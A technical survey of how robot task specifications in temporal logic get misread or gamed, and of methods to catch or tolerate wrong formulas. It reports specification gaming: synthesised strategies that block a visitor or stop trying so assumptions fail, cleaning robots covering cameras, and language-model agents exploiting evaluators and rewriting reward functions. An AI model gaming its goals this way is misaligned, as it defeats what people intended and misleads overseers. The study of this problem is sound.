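The intended formula for the coffee errand is F(k ∧ F o) ∧ G ¬l. Suppose a translator applies the ban only to the first part of the trip, so that "stay out of the lab" becomes "stay out of the lab until you have the coffee". The planner then receives

F(k ∧ F o) ∧ (¬l U k).

This formula is strictly weaker than the intended one. To see what difference it makes, suppose the kitchen is 2 steps from where the robot starts. From the kitchen, the office is 3 steps away through the lab and 6 steps away around it. (These step counts are a constructed example, not measurements.)

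| Route from the kitchen | Steps in total | Intended formula | Misread formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lab | 5 | false | true |
| Around the lab | 8 | true | true |

A planner that minimises steps takes the shortest route from the kitchen to the office, so it goes through the lab on every run. Discounting has the same effect. With a reward of 1 on delivery and γ = 0.9, the lab route is worth 0.59 and the other route 0.43. A planner that only maximises the probability of satisfying the formula ranks the two routes equally, because both are certain to succeed. Its choice may depend on something arbitrary, such as the order in which the program lists the actions.

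The mistake can also stay hidden during the owner's tests. If the lab is locked at the time, the robot takes the 8-step route, which satisfies both formulas. Once someone unlocks the lab, the robot drives through it, although neither the formula nor the planner has changed.

### If the assumptions hold

In this example, only the robot can change anything in the building. But many robots share their space with people, doors and other robots. Reactive synthesis treats a task in such a space as a game between the robot and its surroundings. A synthesis program searches for a strategy, which is a rule that chooses each of the robot's moves based on what has happened so far. The strategy must make the formula true whatever the surroundings do.

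If the surroundings can do anything at all, few tasks are possible. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, use the example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that has to keep visiting every room of a flat. No strategy can ensure this if a door may stay shut forever, so the designer adds the assumption that every door opens again and again. The formula then has the form

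(GF A₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Aₘ) → (GF G₁ ∧ … ∧ GF Gₙ),

where each A is an assumption about the surroundings and each G is something the robot must guarantee. This is the core of GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". The full version adds starting conditions and safety properties on both sides. GR(1) is popular because it is much cheaper to solve. Synthesis for full LTL can take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, while for GR(1) the time grows with the square of the number of states in the game.

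"If the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" is false only when the assumptions hold and the guarantees don't. The robot can therefore win by doing its job or by making an assumption fail. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes. Similarly, the vacuum cleaner can park where it blocks a door, so the door never opens again.

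### The robot that blocks the maze

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) says that synthesis programs regularly produce such strategies. Its main example is a six-cell maze with two robots. The program has to find a strategy for one of them, called "the robot" here. The other, "the visitor", is part of the surroundings.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
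| Upper row | robot's goal | free | visitor's goal |
| Lower row | visitor's start and goal | free | robot's start and goal |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and on the right, so anyone who wants to change rows has to use the middle column. In each round the visitor moves first, by at most one cell, and then the robot does the same. Neither can enter an occupied cell. The robot must visit both of its goals again and again, on the assumption that the visitor does the same with its own:

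(GF v₁ ∧ GF v₂) → (GF r₁ ∧ GF r₂).

Here v₁ and v₂ mean that the visitor is at its lower-left and upper-right goals, respectively, and r₁ and r₂ mean that the robot is at its upper-left and lower-right goals. Without the assumption, the visitor could stop in the middle column forever and make the task impossible.

A sensible strategy is easy to find. The robot waits in its corner until the visitor has gone to the upper row, then moves to the lower middle cell. When the visitor reaches its upper-right goal, the robot goes up and across to the upper left. The two then return in the same way.

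Majumdar and colleagues gave this task to slugs, a synthesis tool for GR(1). It returned a different strategy:

1. If the visitor moves to the lower middle cell, the robot waits.
2. The visitor carries on to the upper row.
3. The robot goes to the lower left cell and stays there forever.

The visitor can now never return to its lower-left goal, so GF v₁ is false. That makes the whole formula true, although the robot never reaches the upper left or goes back to its own corner. If the visitor doesn't move at the start, the robot instead parks in the lower middle cell and traps the visitor in its corner, which makes GF v₂ false.

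This happens because the standard algorithm ranks the states of the game by how close they are to a win. Majumdar and colleagues show on a small game that the algorithm can give the same rank to a state from which the robot can force its way to its goal and a state from which the robot can keep the visitor away from the visitor's goal. Both states count as winning, so a strategy built from these ranks may lead to either.

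### Leaving the visitor a way to its goals

The 2019 paper fixes this by requiring a non-conflicting strategy. After any finite history that can arise while the robot follows its strategy, the visitor must still have some way to continue that satisfies the assumptions about it, though it doesn't have to continue that way.

Like AG EF p, the instruction to keep a way back to the start, this condition isn't a property of single traces, so no LTL formula can express it. Suppose the visitor is free to move but never leaves its corner, and the robot waits in its own corner forever. The sensible strategy produces this trace. So does a second strategy, in which the robot waits for as long as the visitor does but occupies the lower left cell for good once the visitor has gone to the upper row. The strategies differ only in what the robot would do if the visitor moved, yet only the first is non-conflicting.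 For tasks like this, the "behaviours" in T and I therefore have to be whole strategies.

Majumdar and colleagues built the requirement into the synthesis algorithm instead. Its running time still grows with the square of the number of states. They tested it on mazes of several sizes.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
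| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 states, under 1 s | 2,144 states, 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

The standard algorithm blocked the visitor in all five mazes. Its strategies were much smaller because a robot that stands still needs few instructions. In a second test, the visitor could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible. The standard algorithm then found strategies that performed the intended task, and the one for the 3 × 20 maze had 3,926 states. The algorithm could therefore have solved the intended task in the first test, but blocking satisfied the formula equally well.

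A non-conflicting strategy leaves the visitor some way to reach its goals, but the visitor may not be able to use it. In the sensible strategy, the robot stands in the lower middle cell while the visitor is in the upper row. If the visitor has to return to the lower left to recharge before continuing, the robot is in its way. The model doesn't include a battery, so the algorithm can't account for the need to recharge.

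Some assumptions can fail even if the robot does nothing to break them. If one door in the flat stays shut permanently, the vacuum cleaner satisfies its formula even if it stops cleaning. Krishna and colleagues therefore prepare a separate strategy for every set of doors that might keep opening, and none of these strategies blocks a door. While the robot works, it estimates from experience which doors keep opening and increasingly uses the strategy for that set. In their tests, it settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps. The method assumes that the doors' movements are not timed to thwart the robot.

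### Vacuous truth

Logicians call a statement of the form "if p, then q" vacuously true when p is false. "The robot cleaned up every spill" is vacuously true on a day without spills. Likewise, any behaviour in which p never happens satisfies the response pattern G(p → F q).

A formula of the form G(p → F q) is satisfied if p never happens, and usually this is what the person wants. A robot that has to answer the door whenever the bell rings has done nothing wrong on a day when nobody calls. But if the robot can influence whether p happens, it can satisfy the formula by preventing p. For example, it can satisfy G(bell → F door) by disconnecting the bell.

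Bloem and colleagues give an example in which the robot does nothing at all. Read r as "someone asks for coffee" and g as "the robot delivers it":

(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g).

The assumptions are that people keep asking for coffee, and that after a request nobody asks again until a delivery. The guarantee is that the robot delivers one step after each request. A robot that never delivers satisfies this formula because it makes it impossible for both assumptions to hold. After the first request, people must either stop asking, which violates the first assumption, or ask again before a delivery, which violates the second.

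GR(1) tools close this loophole with a stricter rule that requires the robot to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the surroundings keep their safety assumptions. A robot that misses the first delivery has broken a safety guarantee before the surroundings have broken any assumption, so it fails the specification. But the loophole reopens if the guarantee has no deadline, as in G(r → F g), because no finite delay breaks that guarantee.

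The problem is just as real when the robot did not cause the failure. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When too many arrive, the formula is satisfied whatever happens next, so the system may stop serving planes altogether. Similarly, in a bus controller example from Georgescu and colleagues, once the bus has been locked for a single moment, the controller no longer has to serve every request.

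### A delivery robot that stops trying

The same thing happened with a larger task than the toy mazes. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) used slugs to control a simulated robot that has to take butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. Any movement can fail, so the designers had to assume that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

The first version of the assumption was GF(move → X done), where "move" means that the robot is trying to move and "done" means that the attempt has succeeded. The synthesis tool slugs reported that no strategy could guarantee the delivery. After each failure the robot has to write a log entry, and during that step it isn't trying to move, so "move → X done" is vacuously true. The environment could therefore satisfy the assumption even if every movement failed.

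The natural repair is a flag, "pending", that is set when the robot starts to move and cleared only when a movement succeeds. The assumption becomes GF(pending → X done), and log entries no longer satisfy it. With this version, slugs found a strategy. But the robot decides whether to try again. If a movement fails and the robot never makes another attempt, the flag stays set and no movement can succeed, so the assumption is false and the robot no longer has to deliver anything. In the strategy the paper traces in detail, the robot ends up repeating the put-down action forever.

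Conner and colleagues ran this version 44 times, with two ways of encoding the actions and 22 variable orders. Every strategy contained a trap of this kind, a set of states from which the robot could never finish the delivery. When they added a guarantee that the robot must keep retrying whatever is pending, slugs returned the same strategy, because the robot doesn't have to meet either the old guarantee or the new one if an assumption is false.

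They also used the flag in models of a coffee machine and a river-crossing puzzle. Analysis of the formulas showed that the controller could make the assumption fail in these models too, but, as with the locked lab, the strategies that slugs returned happened not to do so.

### Paying for clean-ups

Rewards can also be earned in unintended ways, and some researchers have proposed temporal logic as the remedy. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) repeat the well-known example of an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded each time it cleans up a mess, and so may learn to make messes first. They argue for writing the requirements as a formula and rewarding the robot according to how well it satisfies the formula. In their simulations, a robot arm trained this way learned faster and ended with better scores than with hand-made rewards. But the scores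 measured how well the arm satisfied the formula, so they could not show whether the formula matched what anyone wanted.

The office robot shows what a change of language does and doesn't achieve. In this constructed example, someone spills coffee once, at step 1 of 100, and the robot can do one of three things:

- clean up the spill at step 2 and then wait;
- clean up the spill, then make a new mess at every odd step and clean it up at every even one;
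- cover its camera before the spill and do nothing.

Let u mean "the robot is cleaning up a mess", m "the detector reports a mess" and c "the detector reports a clean floor". The detector reports a clean floor when the picture is black. The table shows the total reward over the 100 steps and whether each formula is true if the pattern continues forever.

| Stated goal | Cleans, then waits | Makes messes and cleans them | Covers the camera |
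|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 per clean-up | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| GF u | false | true | false |
| Penalty of 1 per step with a reported mess | −1 | −50 | 0 |
| G(m → F c) | true | true | true |
| FG c | true | false | true |

GF u, "keep cleaning up", has the same flaw as the reward for each clean-up. It is even a little worse, because once people stop spilling things, the robot can satisfy the formula only by making more messes.

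The response formula G(m → F c) removes the incentive to make messes, because the robot gains nothing from extra clean-ups. The formula still permits messes, whereas the penalty discourages them and FG c rules out an endless series of them. So the improvement comes from describing the state of the floor instead of counting the robot's actions, and a designer can do that in either language.

Covering the camera satisfies the last two formulas and earns the best possible score under the penalty. No formula built from m and c can exclude this plan, because its trace is identical to that of an office where nobody ever spills anything. The designer could add a proposition for a covered camera and forbid it, but the robot could then face the wall, switch off the lights or stay in the corridor. A ceiling camera out of the robot's reach would prevent more of these plans than a longer formula would.

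Learning programs find such loopholes without help. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaning task in which the reward is an imperfect stand-in for the true objective. An agent trained on that reward with a standard method found two ways to exploit the mismatch. Penalizing these exploits removed them from the agent's final policy and restored much of its performance on the true objective, but the researchers had to know about the exploits before they could penalize them.

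### When a better planner makes things worse

People often say that specification errors become more dangerous as machines become more capable. The argument needs four premises:

- The stated goal allows some behaviour that the person doesn't want.
- By the planner's own measure, such as the number of steps, this behaviour beats every acceptable one.
- A weaker planner misses it and a stronger one finds it.
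- The extra ability goes into pursuing the stated goal, not into working out what the person meant.

When all four conditions hold, the stronger planner does worse by the person's standards. The misread coffee errand may or may not meet the conditions, depending on what the planner knows. The example could also include a service passage that avoids the lab and cuts the total to 4 steps, another made-up figure.

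| What is on the planner's map | Best route it finds | Does the person accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| The corridor around the lab | 8 steps, around the lab | yes |
| The corridor and the lab | 5 steps, through the lab | no |
| The corridor, the lab and the passage | 4 steps, by the passage | yes |

The first improvement to the map does harm and the second undoes it. In general, a better planner is harmless if every behaviour that satisfies the formula is acceptable, or if the behaviour that the planner ranks best happens to be acceptable. A better planner can also be safer, because a clumsy robot may end up in the lab by accident.

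More computing power also stops helping once a planner has found the best plan in its model. The slugs tool searches its game completely, which is why it found the blocking strategy in a maze of six cells, though no one would call it intelligent. For planners of this kind, new options matter more than deeper search. Giving a cleaning robot an arm lets it cover its camera, even though the formula hasn't changed.

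The fourth premise is true of slugs because slugs receives only the formula, and no amount of extra search could recover the designer's intention from it. The premise may not hold for a language model that plans from the original sentence, because a stronger model may also interpret that sentence better.

### Evidence from learning agents

Recent evidence on this question comes from agents whose goals are rewards or test scores rather than temporal formulas. Scoring well on the stated objective while failing the intended one is usually called reward hacking.

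Some results support the argument. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) recounts a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents earned more of the stated reward but less of the true one, and the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain level of ability. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in language models that learned to write code for an imperfect evaluator. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the evaluator at a rate of only 0.08. Substantial hacking appeared only in models that showed, when questioned, that they had learned how the evaluator worked. This fits the third premise, because a model has to find a loophole before it can exploit it.

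Other results point the opposite way. *SpecBench* (2026) evaluates coding agents on long tasks, letting them see one set of tests and holding back another. It reports that nearly all models did well on the visible tests, and that the gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though never zero. It attributes this to stronger models being better at inferring what the specification is for, which contradicts the fourth premise. However, a weak model can fail the hidden tests because it programs badly, without exploiting anything, so part of the trend may reflect ordinary skill.

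*EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less often. On problems with ambiguous instructions, though, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) turns a set of simple grid worlds, designed for research on AI safety, into text. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and an objective that it doesn't. Without any training on the task, leading models often scored well on the reward and failed the hidden objective. Further training by trial and error did not correct this in models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and greater size made little difference. The models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy at once, and they settled on it before they came across the safe one. In a world that tests whether an agent lets people interrupt it, models got a high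 hidden score, but only because they had misunderstood how the world worked.

Comparisons between models also mix the effects of ability and training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a sibling model trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey draws no general conclusion about scale from such figures. Artificial test conditions are another difficulty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment in which language models practised on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. Some then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to do so, but in less than 1% of cases. The review treats it as settled that models can behave this way, and the main uncertainty it identifies is whether they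 would do so under natural conditions.

Differences in task difficulty may explain some of the conflicting results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, at five levels of difficulty, with ten runs for each combination. All the games contained deliberate loopholes, including access to the hidden solution. For most models and games, the rate of hacking rose steadily as the game became harder. A model that can win honestly has less to gain from a loophole, so a stronger model should hack less on any fixed set of problems. *EvilGenie* raises the worry that hacking has moved to harder tasks rather than declined over time. If so, a more capable agent will look better on an old benchmark but may still exploit loopholes just as often in real use, where people give it harder tasks.

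## Ways to catch or tolerate a misread goal

Several methods can keep a wrong formula from causing unwanted behaviour. A program can test the formula, a person can read a paraphrase or look at an example run, and a planner with several candidate formulas can look for behaviour that satisfies all of them. These methods deal with different errors because they use different information. Some use only the formula, others also use the original sentence or information about the building, and a few consult the person who gave the command.

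### Checks that need no user

The cheapest checks need only the formula, a model of the building and sometimes the plan.

| Check | Example it flags | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can any trace satisfy the formula? | F l ∧ G ¬l | it both requires and forbids a visit to the lab |
| Can this robot satisfy it here? | F(k ∧ o) | no place is both the kitchen and the office |
| Is it already true at the start? | ¬G epoxy, starting at the charger | the robot has succeeded before it moves |
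| Does every part matter? | (G R) U ¬R | putting "false" in place of G R changes nothing |
| Can the trigger still occur? | G(bell → F door), with the bell disconnected | the plan rules out the condition for good |

The first check searches the formula's automaton for a path to acceptance. The second searches the product, so it can flag a formula that is consistent as logic but hopeless in this building. The third would have exposed the slip in the robot-planning tutorial, where the robot starts off the epoxy. For the fourth, a program replaces one part of the formula at a time with "true" or "false" and tests whether the result is equivalent to the original. If it is, that part has no effect, and the writer presumably meant it to have one. The last check has to wait for a plan. (Non-conflicting synthesis builds a similar requirement into the search for a strategy.)

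The formula for the misread coffee errand, F(k ∧ F o) ∧ (¬l U k), passes all of these checks. The robot can satisfy it but has to move to do so, and every part of the formula affects which routes satisfy it. In general, a program can't detect that a formula is missing a condition if the program was never given that condition.

*VernaCopter* (Van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone planner that translates commands into STL and then runs an optimiser to find a path. If the optimiser finds none, the planner sends an error to a language model, which revises the formula under instructions not to change its meaning. This works when the formula contains a typing error. But if the formula is impossible to satisfy in that space, any version that the drone can satisfy has a different meaning, and the easiest revision may be to drop the condition that the user cared about. It would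 be safer to report the conflict to the user.

### Turning the formula back into words

Back-translation turns the formula into an ordinary sentence, which a person or program compares with the original command. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), one language model translates the formula into English, and another grades how well the result agrees with the command in logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning.

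They tested the grades on STL formulas that GPT-5.2 wrote when given twenty examples. Between 42% and 55% of the formulas were wrong, depending on difficulty. A randomly chosen correct formula got a better grade than a randomly chosen wrong one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a different translator, trained to write formulas in a spatial logic called SpaTiaL, the figure was 87%. A grader that compared the command with the formula, without the English version, did about equally well.

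Asking for the translation several times gives a second signal. Wang and colleagues drew five translations of each command and checked whether they were equivalent. On the STL commands, 78% of the translations were wrong when the five disagreed, but 37.5% were still wrong when all five agreed, because a model can make the same mistake every time. Combining the two signals raised the STL figure from 63% to 71%.

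The reader in these experiments was a language model. The closest test with people is the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, where an English rendering gave no significant gain over the raw formula. But their participants had to judge whether a specification was good enough, and comparing a paraphrase with one's own command may be easier. For the misread errand, a faithful paraphrase would be "Go to the kitchen and later to the office, and stay out of the lab until you reach the kitchen." An attentive user might notice the "until" clause, but a user in a hurry will probably see a kitchen, an office and a ban on the lab, and approve.

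Ambiguous commands are a harder problem for back-translation. The sentence about reaching B or C "while avoiding A" has two readings with different formulas, and it is a fair paraphrase of both. Either formula can therefore be translated back into the user's exact words, which would not reveal a misreading.

### Showing the user what the robot would do

An example run is harder to misread than a sentence. In the LTL surveys, people made fewer mistakes judging traces than writing formulas. Judging an example run is easier still, because the user only has to decide whether the behaviour would be acceptable and doesn't need to know the formula.

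An example run helps identify the intended goal only if it satisfies one candidate formula and not the other. A robot that goes from the corridor to the kitchen, back to the corridor and on to the office satisfies both the intended formula and the misread one, so the user's approval of that run doesn't show which is right. A run from the kitchen through the lab to the office satisfies only the misread formula, so the user can rule that formula out by rejecting the run. For any two formulas that differ in meaning, a program can find a run that satisfies only one of them, using the same search that tests whether they are equivalent.

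This requires a list of candidate formulas, which the method of Fushimi and colleagues supplies. Their parser keeps up to 40 grammatical analyses of a command. Fixed templates turn each analysis into an STL formula, and the program merges equivalent formulas and adds up their scores. In a test on 12 sentences, the seven with a single reading each produced one formula. The five ambiguous ones each produced two to five, including every reading the researchers had identified by hand.

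Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing the user a trajectory for each candidate reading, but they did not test this with users. With five readings, four yes-or-no questions are always enough, because each question about a well-chosen trajectory rules out at least one reading. But the candidates cover only grammatical ambiguities in a small set of phrases with explicit time limits. If the intended reading isn't among them, a user who answers every question correctly still gets a wrong formula, unless the program also allows "none of these".

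VernaCopter shows the user a single planned path. A program first works out, for each object in the scene, whether the drone is inside it always, never or at particular times. A language model compares this description with the command and suggests corrections, and the user then watches the path in a simulator and accepts or rejects it. For the coffee errand, this would reveal a route through the lab as soon as the planner proposed one. But if the lab is locked that day, the user sees and approves a route around it without noticing the mistake. Approval covers only the path shown, so the user would have to check again whenever the building or the planner changes.

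### Planning for several readings at once

Users are not always available, and their answers may leave some doubt. Shah, Li and Shah (2020), in *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, let the planner work with that doubt. Its goal is a probability distribution over a finite set of LTL formulas, where P(φ) is the probability that φ is the true specification. A run earns +1 for each formula that it satisfies and −1 for each that it doesn't, and the paper offers four ways of combining these numbers:

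- most likely: count only the formula with the highest probability;
- maximum coverage: add up the scores of all the formulas, ignoring their probabilities;
- minimum regret: multiply each score by the formula's probability, then add;
- chance-constrained: do the same, but only for the likeliest formulas, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to reach 1 − δ, where δ is the risk that the designer accepts.

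Suppose a translator assigns probability 0.7 to the reading in which the ban on the lab ends once the robot reaches the kitchen, and 0.3 to the reading in which it lasts for the whole errand. As before, the route through the lab takes 5 steps and the route around it takes 8. The longer route satisfies both readings, while the shorter one satisfies only the first.

| Criterion | Score through the lab | Score around the lab | Route |
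|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 1 | 1 | through the lab, because it is shorter |
| Maximum coverage | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | around |
| Minimum regret | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 | around |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | through the lab, because it is shorter |
| Chance-constrained, δ = 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | around |

The detour around the lab satisfies either reading of the goal and takes only three extra steps. If the planner also discounts its rewards, however, a long enough detour scores lower than the route through the lab. With γ = 0.9, the minimum-regret scores are 0.4 × 0.9⁵ = 0.24 through the lab and 0.9⁸ = 0.43 around it. The route through the lab scores higher once the detour takes 14 or more steps in total.

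To find such plans, the method runs the automata for all the formulas in parallel and combines them with a model of the world into one large product. The number of combined states can grow exponentially with the number of formulas, but related formulas share much of their progress, so some combinations never occur. In the paper's example with two formulas, only 5 of the 12 combinations can occur.

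No single run can satisfy conflicting readings. Shah and colleagues give an example with three formulas. The first two, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, forbid a place that the third, with probability 0.8, requires the robot to visit. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two, even though there is only a 20% chance that one of them is right, while minimum regret satisfies the third.

None of the criteria reflects how bad each mistake would be. If a robot is 70% sure that it should inspect the lab and 30% sure that it must never enter, it will go in under minimum regret, because entering scores 0.4 and staying out scores −0.4. Someone with a delicate experiment running in the lab would rather the robot stayed out and asked. A designer could set a larger penalty for violating the "never enter" reading, but that brings back the problem of choosing weights.

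Shah and colleagues tested the approach on a robot arm that sets a dinner table with eight objects, three of which have to be stacked in order. Its beliefs, drawn from 30 human demonstrations, covered 25 formulas, of which the true one was only the fourth most likely. A robot following the most likely formula made many mistakes because that formula lacked one of the ordering rules. Under minimum regret, the robot never tried to break a rule in the evaluation runs. It also varied the least, using fewer of the 6,720 valid placement orders in 20,000 simulated runs than the chance-constrained versions did. Satisfying every reading usually reduces variety, because the robot also obeys some rules that nobody intended.

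The method depends on the candidate set containing the right formula or one close to it. If all 25 candidates had lacked the same ordering rule, a robot minimizing regret would have had no reason to follow that rule.

### Learning formulas from demonstrations

The dinner-table beliefs came from a method that Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) later extended in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. They assume that a task is a conjunction of three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks the robot must eventually complete, and rules that one subtask must not come before another. The designer supplies the propositions, the labelling function and a prior probability for each formula. The program then uses Bayes' theorem to work out which formulas best explain what the teacher did.

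Suppose someone steers a robot from the corridor to the kitchen and then to the office, and never enters the lab. At least three formulas of this form fit:

- F k ∧ F o, with two clauses;
- F k ∧ F o ∧ (¬o U k), with three;
- F k ∧ F o ∧ (¬o U k) ∧ G ¬l, with four.

Shah and colleagues prefer the strictest formula that fits, because it would be a coincidence if the teacher kept to a rule that wasn't part of the task. In their likelihood function, each extra clause doubles the probability of every demonstration that satisfies it. After three such demonstrations, the formula with four clauses is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely as the one with two, before accounting for the prior. The function doesn't account for how easy each clause was to satisfy. If the lab was locked throughout, adding the ban on entering it still makes a formula 8 times as likely, although the teacher couldn't have broken that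 ban.

More data of the same kind can't remove this ambiguity. Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, survey methods for learning LTL from examples and explain why fitting the data is a weak test. If all the examples show good behaviour, the formula "true" fits them. If some show bad behaviour, a program can always construct a formula that lists the positions at which good and bad examples differ, which fits perfectly without capturing any pattern. Learning methods therefore add a preference among fitting formulas, which is sensible but doesn't come from the teacher. Many look for the shortest formula that fits. For good examples alone, one method limits the length and looks for a fitting formula such that no logically stronger formula within the limit also fits.

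Other methods get more out of each demonstration by considering what else the teacher could have done. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020) assumes that the teacher is trying to keep some cost low, and uses lower-cost trajectories to narrow down the formulas. Taking the 8-step route is evidence of a ban on entering the lab if the 5-step route through it is open, but not if the lab is locked. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) also uses an MDP model of the environment to estimate how probable each specification is.

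Shah, Kamath and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the learned formula and the true one, both in a synthetic domain and in table setting. But a learned formula can score high on similarity and omit an important rule. In the dinner-table experiment, the beliefs were 85% similar to the truth, and their most likely formula still left out a rule that the robot then broke many times.

The robot can also ask about the cases it is unsure of. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) describes a method in which the robot carries out the run whose acceptability is most uncertain, and the teacher says whether it was acceptable. For example, the robot may be choosing between two formulas for setting a table. Both require the bowl and forbid the fork, but one, which has a probability of 0.3, also requires the plate to go down before the bowl. (The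 paper reverses the relation between them, stating that every run that satisfies the looser formula also satisfies the stricter one.) Placing the plate and then the bowl would teach the robot nothing, because both formulas allow it. If the robot places only the bowl, the teacher's answer almost settles which formula is right.

In a study where users taught a robot to set a table this way, the learned beliefs had an average similarity of 0.86 to the true specification (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92). The method assumes the teacher's verdicts are always correct. It is also better suited to tasks like setting a table than to tasks in dangerous places, because a robot that is unsure whether it may enter the lab would enter it to find out. A simulated run is safer for questions like that.

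### Translations with a statistical guarantee

The methods so far give no figure for how often a wrong formula gets through. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a success rate, such as 95%, and asks for help often enough to reach it. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns a rough measure of confidence into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

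The program builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step it asks a language model ten times for the next operator or proposition, merges near-synonyms such as "red box" and "red package", and counts the votes. Models are often confident and wrong, so the raw votes are a poor guide. The program calibrates them in advance on 200 commands whose correct formulas it knows:

1. For each command, it finds the lowest share of votes that the correct answer received at any step, from either of two models. The command's score is 1 minus that share.
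2. It sorts the 200 scores and, for a target of 95%, takes the 191st smallest. Suppose this is 0.7.
3. For a new command, it keeps every answer that gets at least 1 − 0.7 = 30% of the votes.
4. If one answer remains, the program adds it to the formula. If several remain, it consults the second model and keeps the answers that both support. If there are still several, it asks the user.

When no correct answer remains, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

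The guarantee follows from how the new command's score ranks against the calibration scores. If the command comes from the same source as the other 200, its score is equally likely to take any place among the 201. The chance that it is no higher than the 191st calibration score is then at least 191/201, or just over 95%. Whenever that happens, the correct answer remains an option at every step, and the program or the user can choose it.

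Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this on delivery and transport commands, with GPT-4o as the main model and DeepSeek-V3 as the second. The last column gives the results when they kept the same calibration but switched to unfamiliar tasks, such as relaying messages and answering questions.

| Target | Success rate | Formulas that needed the user | The same, without the second model | Success rate on unfamiliar tasks |
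|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 30% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 36% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 36.5% | 84.5% |

Simply taking the most common answer at each step succeeded 87.4% of the time on a separate sample of familiar tasks. The second model settled most of the doubtful cases that would otherwise have gone to the user. But on unfamiliar tasks, the program failed far more often and consulted the user hardly more often. At the 99% setting, it consulted the user about only 6% of the formulas and got 15.5% wrong.

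The coverage figure is an average over commands, so it does not give the chance that a particular formula is right, and a user who mostly gives harder commands may see more failures. The figure also assumes that the user always picks the correct answer. The question is about the next symbol of a half-built formula, so the user needs to know some LTL, and the LTL surveys give little reason to expect perfect answers.

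Wang and colleagues use a related technique that never asks the user to complete a formula. Their program combines the back-translation grade with the agreement between repeated translations to decide whether to accept or withhold each formula. It guarantees a limit on the share of all commands that result in an accepted but wrong formula, though the share of accepted formulas that are wrong can be higher. With a limit of 10%, the program accepted about 35% of GPT-5.2's STL translations, so up to 29% of those could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Under the same limit, random selection could accept about 21%, and a score that perfectly separated correct from wrong translations could accept about 63%. The program accepted 89% of translations from the SpaTiaL translator, which made fewer mistakes. For LTL, where more than half of GPT-5.2's formulas were wrong, it could not certify a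 10% limit and withheld everything.

To handle unfamiliar commands, Wang and colleagues added a filter that rejects any sentence too different from those in a stored collection. They calibrated the program on STL commands of one difficulty and tested it on another, in six combinations. Without the filter, the share of commands with an accepted but wrong formula exceeded the 10% limit in some combinations, and the filter lowered that share in most cases. But the filter compares only sentences, so it does not reject a familiar sentence when the speaker means something unusual by it.

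Under both guarantees, a formula is correct if it is equivalent to a reference. If the reference doesn't match what the user wanted, a translation that repeats the mistake counts as a success. For example, the data of Sundarsingh and colleagues includes the command "Never pick up crate 8", for which the paper prints the formula G ¬*crate_8*. The paper defines *crate_8* as true when the robot is near the crate and uses a different proposition, *p_crate_8*, for picking it up, so the printed formula forbids the robot to go near crate 8. A translator that learned this pattern would score well, but its robots would stay away from crates they had only been told not to pick up.

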